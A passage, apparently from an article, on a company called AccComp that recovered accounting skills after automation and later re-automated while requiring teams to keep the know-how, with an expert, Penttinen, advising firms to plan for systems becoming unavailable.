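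Penttinen thinks the hardest part is deciding which skills to keep, since work that looks redundant now may matter when technology or the law changes. He advises companies to ask how likely each of their systems is to become unavailable and what they would do then. Few companies would want to keep every skill, and the accountants at AccComp were not grateful to have theirs back. Sue disliked spending most of her time on depreciation. Her manager valued the recovered know-how but said the business's thin margins made automation the better choice. AccComp later tried again to automate the repetitive parts of the work, this time requiring each team to know how to do the work themselves.
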